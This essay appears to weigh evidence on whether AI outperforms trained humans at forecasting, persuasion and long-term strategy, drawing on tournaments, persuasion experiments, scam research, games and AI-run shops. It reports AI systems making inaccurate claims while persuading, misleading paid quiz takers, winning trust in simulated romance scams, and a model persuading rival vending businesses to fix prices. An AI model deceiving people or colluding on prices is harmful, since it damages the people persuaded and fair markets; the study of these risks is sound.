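Tournament questions are mostly about whether something will happen by a certain date, but governments and companies often need to know what would happen if they did something. A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

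Causal questions are harder still. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be weak in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The correct answer could be yes even if their policies did no harm, because a weak economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then continue. To isolate the effect of a Democratic win, a forecaster has to compare cases that are alike in everything except who wins.

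Ten relevant yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations. That is far too many for a human team to consider, but an AI system can do it, so people may eventually lose their lead here. The answers are hard to check because history happens only once. The institute is therefore testing forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

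AI systems and people have both done badly at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, and in September OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. Experts disagree about whether the usual forecasting methods fail for AI or forecasters were just unlucky. AI skills tend to improve together, so a single unlucky misjudgment could account for many of the underestimates.

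Little is known about forecasts over several years. The Cups cover about four months, and the questions that ForecastBench had resolved by spring 2026 were skewed towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes that human judgement still has an edge over longer periods, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

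Alexander ran into this limit when he asked about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, rejected the forecasts because he thought the question was too unlike those the systems had been shown to answer well. He admitted that rejecting the first forecast that conflicted with his views looked bad.

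### Would a plateau settle the argument?

Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but he has not found a decisive refutation of their forecasting prediction, so he proposes waiting to see whether it holds. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he thinks there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI becomes far better than the best forecasters, he expects it to far surpass the best people in other skills too. In July 2026 he thought the trend would be fairly clear within a year and the answer decisive within two.

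Reeves replied in AGI Friday that this gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit. He regards forecasting as an exception, so a plateau there would fit both his view and theirs and could not help decide between them. He is more willing to accept persuasion as a test.

His reply is convincing about a plateau, but a large AI lead would still show that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about forecasting, the example they chose themselves, and that Reeves was wrong too.

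A plateau could also be hard to recognise. If the Pros use better AI each year, their forecasts may improve as fast as the bots', and the gap would stay near zero while both moved far beyond the human level of 2024. To detect this improvement, Metaculus would need a fixed comparison, such as an old model it never updates. A pause in the progress of language models would also produce a plateau, so a plateau would be evidence of a limit in forecasting only if the same models kept getting better at other things.

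### How the prediction stands

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Most of the evidence from 2026 shows parity, which is consistent with their prediction. However, none of the main results isolates geopolitical questions, which the contests mix with questions about oil prices, sport and company reports. In spring, Metaculus's bots did slightly worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions and slightly better on numerical ones, though Wilson warns that these samples are too small for firm conclusions.

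AI systems may already have a small lead, but the tournaments are too short to establish or rule out a lead of 0.01 in Brier score. It is also unclear from the prediction whether a lead that small would be meaningful.

AI systems have not yet shown a large lead over a professional team. The upper end of the interval for spring puts the bots 2.4 points ahead, whereas the Pros won by 20 points in mid-2025. Those 20 points are also a problem for the claim about the limit, because they show how quickly AI was improving just before it drew level. AI could have reached the limit just as it caught up with the Pros, but that would be a coincidence unless the Pros were already at the limit.

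A large lead would take far fewer questions to detect than a small one. By the same calculation as for the Cups, a Brier score advantage of 0.03 would equal the margin of error after about 100 questions, and about 200 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Two seasons of Metaculus's contest between Pros and bots could therefore be enough to refute the prediction.

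## Persuasion: AI against trained human persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. A fair test must therefore compare AI with trained human persuaders and measure whether each can get people to do something that leaves them worse off.

Most experiments don't test whether a persuader can get people to act against their own interests, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor made to earlier tests in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Changing someone's opinion or getting them to make a small gift to charity doesn't show that the persuader could talk an employee into revealing a password, or a widow into sending her savings to a stranger.

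Later experiments differ in how much a person could lose by being persuaded. The mildest outcome is a changed opinion, followed by a signature or a gift of a few pence, then money lost through bad advice, and finally serious harm. AI has beaten trained human persuaders when people had little or nothing to lose, but there is less evidence when the potential loss is larger.

### Changing opinions

Early comparisons of AI and human persuaders gave conflicting results, which *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes largely to differences in context. The largest experiments had no human persuaders, but they help to explain what makes AI persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their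 agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for it in conversation.

Models told to be "as persuasive as you can" moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, while appeals to the person's moral values persuaded less than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points.

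Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web access to check 466,769 of the claims, and rated 81% as accurate. But a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

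If the number of claims matters most in persuasion, a system that writes several paragraphs in a second should have an advantage over anyone who has to type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested several leading models against five groups of people. Over four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy issues, and the control group talked with an AI system about a non-political topic.

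| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | 16 paid hours in all, half of them coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

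The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, and the best persuader in each expert group won £1,000. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than 1.5 times as much as the debaters did before coaching. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated each human persuader's results separately, and none did better than the AI average.

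The experts were well prepared but had few tools during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether they could consult notes or search the web as they wrote. The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but could not use it in the contest. They were therefore closer to unaided humans than to people using the same AI.

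These restrictions matter because the AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

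A file of prepared paragraphs would count as a simple tool under almost any reading of the prediction, and pasting from it might have narrowed the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the ban may have slowed the human persuaders. Even without the ban, a debater would have had to read each message and find a suitable paragraph, so she would probably still have been slower than the AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think speed seldom matters outside tasks such as chess, but it decided the result in these arguments about government policy. Limited patience, a human failing they make some allowance for, explains much less of the AI's advantage. The human persuaders did not get worse over a series of conversations, and the slowed-down AI only tied with the coached debaters even though its conversations ran for more turns.

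### Signatures and small gifts

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which AI asked people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour, so even if AI changes opinions more than debaters do, it may not be better at getting people to act.

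The last experiment in the 2026 contest directly tested whether persuaders could get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers, at £140 an hour, from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both asked participants to donate to that charity. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus from the study.

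Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7p. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of about 15p is much more certain, with an interval from 11p to 18p. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

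The professionals lost while raising money for a cause they knew well, but typing to donors was unfamiliar because canvassers usually talk to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to charity tests also applies to this result. Giving away 21p of an unexpected pound is a smaller sacrifice than the £20 in the tests they criticised, and many of the donors may have been glad to help.

### Paying for bad advice

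Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came closer to the self-interest condition by paying people for resisting bad advice. Their first experiment had 1,242 participants. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer the researchers had assigned them to promote, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI system and might not be helpful.

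When persuaders were assigned a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time after talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% after talking to a person. Quiz takers on their own were right 70% of the time. Misleading human persuaders lowered this to 62%, and Claude lowered it to 55%, a drop about twice as large. In this study, quiz takers who accepted a wrong answer lost a small amount of real money.

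The human persuaders were weaker than the prediction requires, because they were ordinary online participants who had a reason to try hard but no training. Liu and colleagues also banned web searches and AI tools, so the quiz takers could not look up the answers. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the first experiment's human persuaders, though it was better at misleading people.

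Claude's advantage was about 13 percentage points at the start of the quiz and fell by about one point with each question. After a quiz taker had remained confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments for the wrong one, she followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. A persuader who deals with the same person repeatedly may therefore do worse than a single conversation suggests.

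The prediction is also ambiguous about whether people must know they are acting against their self-interest. A quiz taker who lost money by following bad advice didn't know, because she thought she was choosing the right answer. If the prediction covers only people who know, it also excludes most fraud, since the victims expect to make a profit. That would leave out much of what people fear from persuasive AI, so it makes more sense to count deception.

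*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also used small stakes. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to steer their choices about public policy, investments or food supplements, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Talking to the model made people more willing to stake a bonus of about £1 on their investment plan. It had no significant effect on their willingness to spend a bonus on a supplement or donate it to a political cause. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether the model persuades better than people do. It does suggest that success with one kind of request may not carry over to another.

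### The costly end: fraud

The most direct test would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues explain that researchers cannot defend causing participants real harm, so they use small losses instead. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), the closest study of fraud, had the same limit. It examines romance-baiting scams, in which criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text message and then steer the victim into a fake investment.

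In one experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system. At the end of the week, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the person. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

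This shows that AI can win trust over several days, which the short political chats could not test. But the difference in compliance amounts to only six people, and the two partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and the other for productivity. Installing a free app for a new friend is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Gressel and colleagues point out that their staff lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, so the comparison may understate what the best human fraudsters can do.

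All 34 scam insiders interviewed for the study from late 2024 onwards said that their operations used ChatGPT every day, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. Scammers who work this way are tool-augmented humans. None of the insiders reported an AI system that ran a whole scam, and the gangs left the last stage, when victims hand over large sums, to their most skilled people.

This practice fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but is weak evidence for it. A gang that has spent weeks on a victim has good reason not to experiment at the last moment, even if AI would do as well. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling this stage because it requires improvisation and close attention to the victim's doubts, but nobody has compared people and AI at it.

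### Resistance is not chance

Narayanan and Kapoor list persuasion among the tasks with a high irreducible error, but the idea fits persuasion less well than forecasting, because a persuader tries to change the outcome while a forecaster can't affect the events she predicts. Luck plays some part, since a request that fails today might have worked when the person was in a better mood. But the main obstacle is that people refuse, and how firmly they refuse depends on the request and how it's made.

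Suppose we ask 100 people to lend a stranger £5,000. Perhaps 90 would refuse whatever anyone said, and an ideal persuader could win over the other ten. The ceiling is then 10%, but a trained salesman might persuade nine people or only two. Even when strong resistance makes success rare for everyone, one persuader can still do several times as well as another.

The experts were well below the ceiling for changing opinions. The canvassers, tournament winners and debaters achieved between 7 and 10 points, and individuals within each group differed little. Without the AI's result, a researcher could easily have mistaken this range for the limit. The births contest would likewise have suggested too low a limit if nobody had estimated the ceiling separately. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that propose a hard psychological limit on how far people can be persuaded, but their experiments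 do not locate it.

A much lower ceiling could make AI and people tie at persuading someone to do something costly. If hardly anyone would give away their savings after one chat, both would score close to zero. Longer campaigns do succeed, though. According to figures that Gressel and colleagues cite, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. We don't know how much better an ideal persuader would do than human fraudsters.

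How well people resist persuasion also depends on the tools they have. Liu and colleagues barred quiz takers from checking what they heard, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window. Outside an experiment, a pensioner could ask her own AI system whether an investment is genuine. Such help could matter, because people are poor at spotting false claims unaided. In the 2026 contest, participants' impressions that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05). But the help has to be good, and three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues ran through them.

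### Success per conversation and in total

An AI system could persuade far more people than a human can without being more persuasive in any single conversation. Suppose a fraudster persuades one person in 100 and has time for 500 long conversations a year, so he defrauds five people. An AI system that persuades only one person in 200 but holds 50,000 conversations a year defrauds 250, which is fifty times as much harm. It would still lose the contest that Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have in mind, because it persuades a smaller share of the people it talks to.

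How soon scam gangs switch to AI depends on cost. In one scam operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, which is mostly scripted writing. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that forcing trafficked people to do this work was still cheaper than paying for AI. The researchers expect that to change as AI prices fall and police raids make large compounds riskier.

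Being able to hold more conversations increases influence only if people are willing to talk. In the 2026 contest, participants received about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would argue about policy with a stranger for that long without pay. Platforms can also make it harder for AI systems to reach people, for instance by checking identities.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also did not detect any effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign could try to make up for this with regular conversations, which AI makes affordable, but it is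 unknown whether the effects would add up. The quiz results suggest that people may stop listening once they have caught the AI misleading them.

People who use AI also gain its advantage in numbers. A charity or a criminal gang with the same system can hold just as many conversations, so any persuader with AI has this advantage over those without it. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tools give people power, but it does little to reassure the people being persuaded.

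### What would test the prediction

The evidence contradicts the reasoning behind the prediction more clearly than the prediction itself. Trained people were not close to the limit at changing opinions or raising small donations in text conversations, and AI beat them by margins that would matter to most campaigners and charities. Whether AI would also beat them at getting people to harm themselves is untested. The experienced debaters and canvassers talked to people who had little to lose, and the quiz takers, who could lose money, faced untrained persuaders.

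The argument from tools is untested here too, because no experiment gave trained persuaders the AI they were competing against. A canvasser with Claude might have done better than Claude alone by adding a personal touch, or worse by cutting facts that would have persuaded people.

A better experiment would let participants earn perhaps £50 over a week and then have a persuader try to talk them into spending it on something worthless. Researchers could compare an AI system working alone with experienced salespeople using their own prepared material, and with experienced salespeople using the same system. They could refund the money afterwards, as long as participants did not expect the refund. Even then, participants would have only £50 at stake, much less than their life savings.

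## Strategy: games with hidden information and the running of companies

Running a company or a country requires persuasion and plans that may take years to succeed. In 2022 Barak and Edelman argued that AI will gain little advantage over people in long-term strategy. They were asking whether AI systems could take control from humanity, and they accepted for the sake of argument that AI would one day far outperform today's humans in many fields. But they thought AI should be compared with future humans, who will have AI tools of their own, rather than with today's humans.

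### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman classify goals by how soon somebody can judge the work. Designing a bridge or writing software is a short-term goal because engineers can test the result before anyone relies on it. Planning a company's next decade is a long-term goal because nobody can judge the plan with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman consider the relevant contest to be between people with short-term AI systems and an AI system that makes long-term plans. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI.

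A human chief executive without the rival's long-term planner faces a harder test than a human who has the same AI as the rival. If people could still keep up, the argument that tools let humans compete with AI would hold even where they lacked the best tool.

The main reason to think they could is that prediction gets harder the further ahead you look. A good weather model helps a lot in forecasting tomorrow's weather, but for the same day next year it does no better than the average for the month. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in business and politics, where many people react to each other. Simple rules are often good enough at very short range and nothing beats them at very long range, so extra intelligence helps most in between.

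Barak and Edelman describe two ways in which a company could use a very capable AI system. An AI adviser suggests a decision and explains it in terms that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through thousands of variations. The company would have to follow the strategy blindly for years to get any benefit. They see little or no evidence that such elaborate plans work in an unpredictable world, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

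They also expect long-term planners to be hard to train. An AI system that learns by trial and error may get its reward only at the end of a plan, and any step can lead to a dead end. If each step has a 1% chance of doing so, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only 0.004% get through 1,000. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't go back this way.

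The two kinds of work differ less sharply than the argument suggests. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many executives, by contrast, mostly worry about the next quarter.

### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their view with a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched Swedish men's scores on cognitive tests for military service with their later jobs. Heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on average, near the 80th percentile. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2 standard deviations, near the 88th percentile, but the heads of these firms earned about three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders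 would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

This doesn't follow, because firms also select leaders for other traits. If success as a chief executive depended equally on ten unrelated traits, including cognitive ability, and firms picked the best 1% of candidates overall, those chosen would average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in each trait. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure, even though cognitive ability would matter as much as any of the other nine traits.

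Other Swedish data fit this explanation. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer reported in 2018 that the median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, other personal traits and height. Doctors, by contrast, must pass years of exams that reward the same skills as the cognitive test.

The scores that Barak and Edelman cite also rise with firm size, from 5.8 for heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 for those with 250 or more. If larger firms need longer plans, the argument implies that the scores should fall with firm size.

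Barak and Edelman accept that firms might do better with cleverer chief executives, but they think firms that pay so much would have noticed. That is a fair point about the available candidates, because a firm that insists on a brilliant person usually has to give up something else. An AI system might not involve the same trade-off. In the example with ten traits, the average person chosen ranks about 1 in 260 overall. Someone who matched that person in nine traits but was five standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability would rank about 1 in 30,000.

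That calculation assumes more cognitive ability keeps helping beyond the human range. The Swedish scores can't confirm this because they come only from humans.

### Good strategy without long-range prediction

A strategist can also do well without seeing far ahead. Suppose a retailer knows that one of two towns will grow, but not which. A large shop in the right town would earn £1 million and one in the wrong town would lose £600,000, so choosing by coin toss would earn £200,000 on average. If the retailer thinks to keep both options open, and can reserve a site in each town for £150,000 in total until the answer is clear, it earns £850,000 for certain without a better forecast.

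Quick reactions can similarly make up for poor foresight, since a firm that notices a change in demand within a day has less need to predict it. A strategist can also make the future more predictable, for instance by signing a long contract with a supplier or buying a competitor.

These methods weaken the claim that an all-AI firm's advantage must shrink as the horizon grows, but they don't show that such a firm would win, because a human chief executive with AI advisers can use them too. Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much in manipulating people, which they compared to talking a dog out of a bone. The experiments in which AI changed more opinions than elite debaters are evidence against this view, at least when people have little to lose.

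### Poker: a thin edge over many hands

Games with hidden information are a partial test, because players must act without knowing what their opponents hold or intend. In 2019 Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker.

Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done, then chose the better ones more often in later hands. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game and cost less than $150 in computing. According to Facebook AI (2019), Pluribus refined this strategy during play by looking only a few moves ahead. It assumed that each player would then play the rest of the hand in one of four ways, such as folding or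 raising more often. It also calculated what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets wouldn't reveal its cards.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report a 10,000-hand experiment in which one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time. The five came from a group of 13, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. It was 100 chips, and each player started with 10,000, so Pluribus gained about five chips a hand.

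Luck affects the result of a hand much more than this edge does. Brown and Sandholm corrected for part of it, for example by subtracting what a strong hand would be expected to win. The correction cut the variance of the results by a factor of about nine and left a standard error of 0.025 big blinds a hand over 10,000 hands. These figures imply that a single hand's uncorrected result has a standard deviation of about 7.5 big blinds, more than 150 times the edge.

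Over *n* hands, the expected gain is 0.048 × *n*, while the standard deviation due to luck is only 7.5 × √*n*, because good and bad hands partly cancel out. The edge therefore overtakes luck if the game goes on long enough:

| Hands | Expected gain in big blinds | Standard deviation due to luck | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 75 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 237 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 480 | 750 | 74% |
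| 100,000 | 4,800 | 2,372 | 98% |

The professionals played about 180 hands an hour at four tables, so 100,000 hands would take them about 14 working weeks. A chief executive who makes ten major decisions a year would need 10,000 years to make 100,000.

Pluribus won less decisively than one would expect of a "superhuman" player. The result was significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.028), but a two-sided 95% confidence interval would just include zero. In a second format, one professional at a time played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Facebook AI reports that Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, lost only 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.0, so Pluribus may have been no better than he was.

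The players could take as long as they liked over a decision, so time pressure does not explain Pluribus's win. But Brown and Sandholm told them not to use any software to form their strategy while playing, so they competed as unaided humans. Darren Elias, one of the professionals, thought that Pluribus's main strength was mixing its actions at random in the right proportions, which most people can't do consistently. A simple random number generator could have supplied the randomness, though the players would still have had to work out the proportions. Professionals with a program that also worked out the proportions might have closed the gap.

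### Diplomacy: winning without much diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy depends on negotiation much more than poker does. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They make private agreements, which they are free to break, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero, an AI system that Meta presented in 2022, played 40 games in an online league against people who had not been told which games included an AI system. It scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This was a strong result, but it did not show that Cicero was better than the best human players.

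Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, then ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, including some top players. Cicero won nearly all of them, but the human players could reliably tell which player was Cicero, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were.

To measure how much Cicero's messages mattered, Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of it play each other in 180 games, with three copies able to send messages and four unable to. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 *supply centers*, the territories that players need to win, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages may matter more against people, who can be flattered or frightened, but Cicero seems to have won mainly through its moves.

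Cicero chose its messages to fit its plans for the current turn, without considering how they might affect a relationship later in the game. It beat human players even though it lacked part of what people regard as long-term strategy in Diplomacy. A person who handled the alliances and left the moves to Cicero might do better than Cicero alone, which would be the kind of positive human contribution that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

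### Stratego: a large margin despite the luck

In the war game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it attacks or is attacked. DeepNash, the program described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the top three on the online platform Gravon but did not surpass the best human players.

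Three years later Ataraxos did. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) matched it against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for over 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. With draws counted as half, it scored 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 points on the Elo scale used in chess. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

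Ataraxos has one network that suggests moves and another that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the play so far. Before each move, it draws several possible arrangements from the second network, plays out its options against each and favors moves that do well across them. It can therefore choose a move without identifying the real arrangement, much like the retailer who keeps two sites available, though Ataraxos can compare many more possibilities.

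Niemeijer had good conditions. The games were spread over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare, he earned a bonus for each win or draw, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play. The paper's main text doesn't mention him using any software, so he was probably close to an unaided human. A program that tracked the likely identity of each piece might have helped him.

Strong Stratego players have to take risks and vary their play, so a top player sometimes loses to a weaker one. Max Roelofs, three times a runner-up at the world championship, describes the margins at the top as razor thin. But the score of 85% shows that luck still left room for a better player to win much more often. Like the elite debaters, the best Stratego players were about equally good but not close to the limit of what was possible.

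A similar result followed in Generals.io, an online game in which two players build armies on a map and see only the squares next to their own. In Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the program beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. Speed probably helped, because each turn lasts only half a second. Much of the skill lies in guessing where the enemy's base is, and the program seems to have learned to do this. After first contact with the enemy, but before the base was visible, one part of its network focused on the right block of nine squares in 32% of turns, compared with less than 2% for a random guess.

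### Why a company is harder to practise on

The games show that unpredictable opponents and hidden information don't keep AI close to the human level. The games are much weaker evidence about strategy over years, because a hand of poker takes a minute or so, Cicero's league games took about two hours, and the rules stay the same throughout.

As in chess, AI systems can practise these games very quickly. The simulator for Generals.io runs more than 40 million turns a second on a single graphics chip. An average training game lasted about 730 turns, and the program learned only from whether it won. Barak and Edelman expected such distant rewards to cause trouble, and at first they did, because the untrained program hardly ever found the enemy base by accident. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting with the two bases two to six squares apart and moving them further apart as the program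 improved.

An AI can therefore learn long plans from a single reward at the end, provided that somebody can build a simulator and make the early tasks easier. Sokota and colleagues likewise suggest that their methods could solve many practical problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Nobody has such a simulator for a car maker's next ten years, including its customers, its rivals and the governments that regulate it.

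### AI shopkeepers

AI systems have begun to run small businesses, which is closer to Barak and Edelman's thought experiment. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from the company Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, sold metal cubes at a loss, and didn't accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15.

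A competent shopkeeper with a pocket calculator would have avoided these mistakes, and none of them resulted from the future being unpredictable. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether intelligence helps AI less over long horizons.

A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive to keep it disciplined, but this helped little. The chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Firm procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more.

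Simulated shops allow fairer comparisons. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering goods by email and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person, but the human figure comes from a single run by one participant. Claude was also unreliable and sold nothing in its worst run. In some runs, models mistakenly acted as if a delivery had arrived or the business had closed, and they never recovered.

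A later version of the test covers a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended it with an average of about $8,000, well above earlier models but far below the roughly $60,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn. In a variant with competing machines, the model persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Price fixing shapes events instead of predicting them, and it would be illegal in most real markets.

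Several newer models have appeared since then, so these scores aren't the limit of what AI can do today. They show fast progress at staying organised over hundreds of small decisions. But running a vending machine means adjusting prices and stock as sales figures come in, and a simulated year of this work includes few choices that take years to judge.

### AI advice to entrepreneurs

The AI adviser, the other half of the thought experiment, has been tested in a larger trial. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions through WhatsApp. On average, the assistant had no significant effect on how their businesses performed. Owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

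An adviser therefore doesn't automatically make a business stronger, even though the owner can ignore its advice. Like the doctors who overruled correct diagnoses, the owners had to judge which suggestions to follow. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial lasted only months. The trial also included no businesses run by GPT-4 alone, so it can't measure how much the owners contributed.

A direct test of Barak and Edelman's two-firm comparison would require a very large or very long trial. If an AI chief executive raised a firm's growth by 3 percentage points a year, and the growth of similar firms varied with a standard deviation of 30 points, a one-year trial would need almost 1,600 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A ten-year trial would need about 160 in each group if each firm's growth varied independently from year to year, but the AI system being tested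 would be ten years old by the end.

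## Speed and copying: what a person with tools still lacks

An AI shopkeeper whose decisions are no better than a person's could still run a thousand shops at once. The contests in diagnosis, forecasting and strategy mostly score single answers or games, so they don't measure how many answers a system can give or how quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow, but an AI system can also work in many places at once and pass on a skill by copying it.

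### Speed, parallel work and copying

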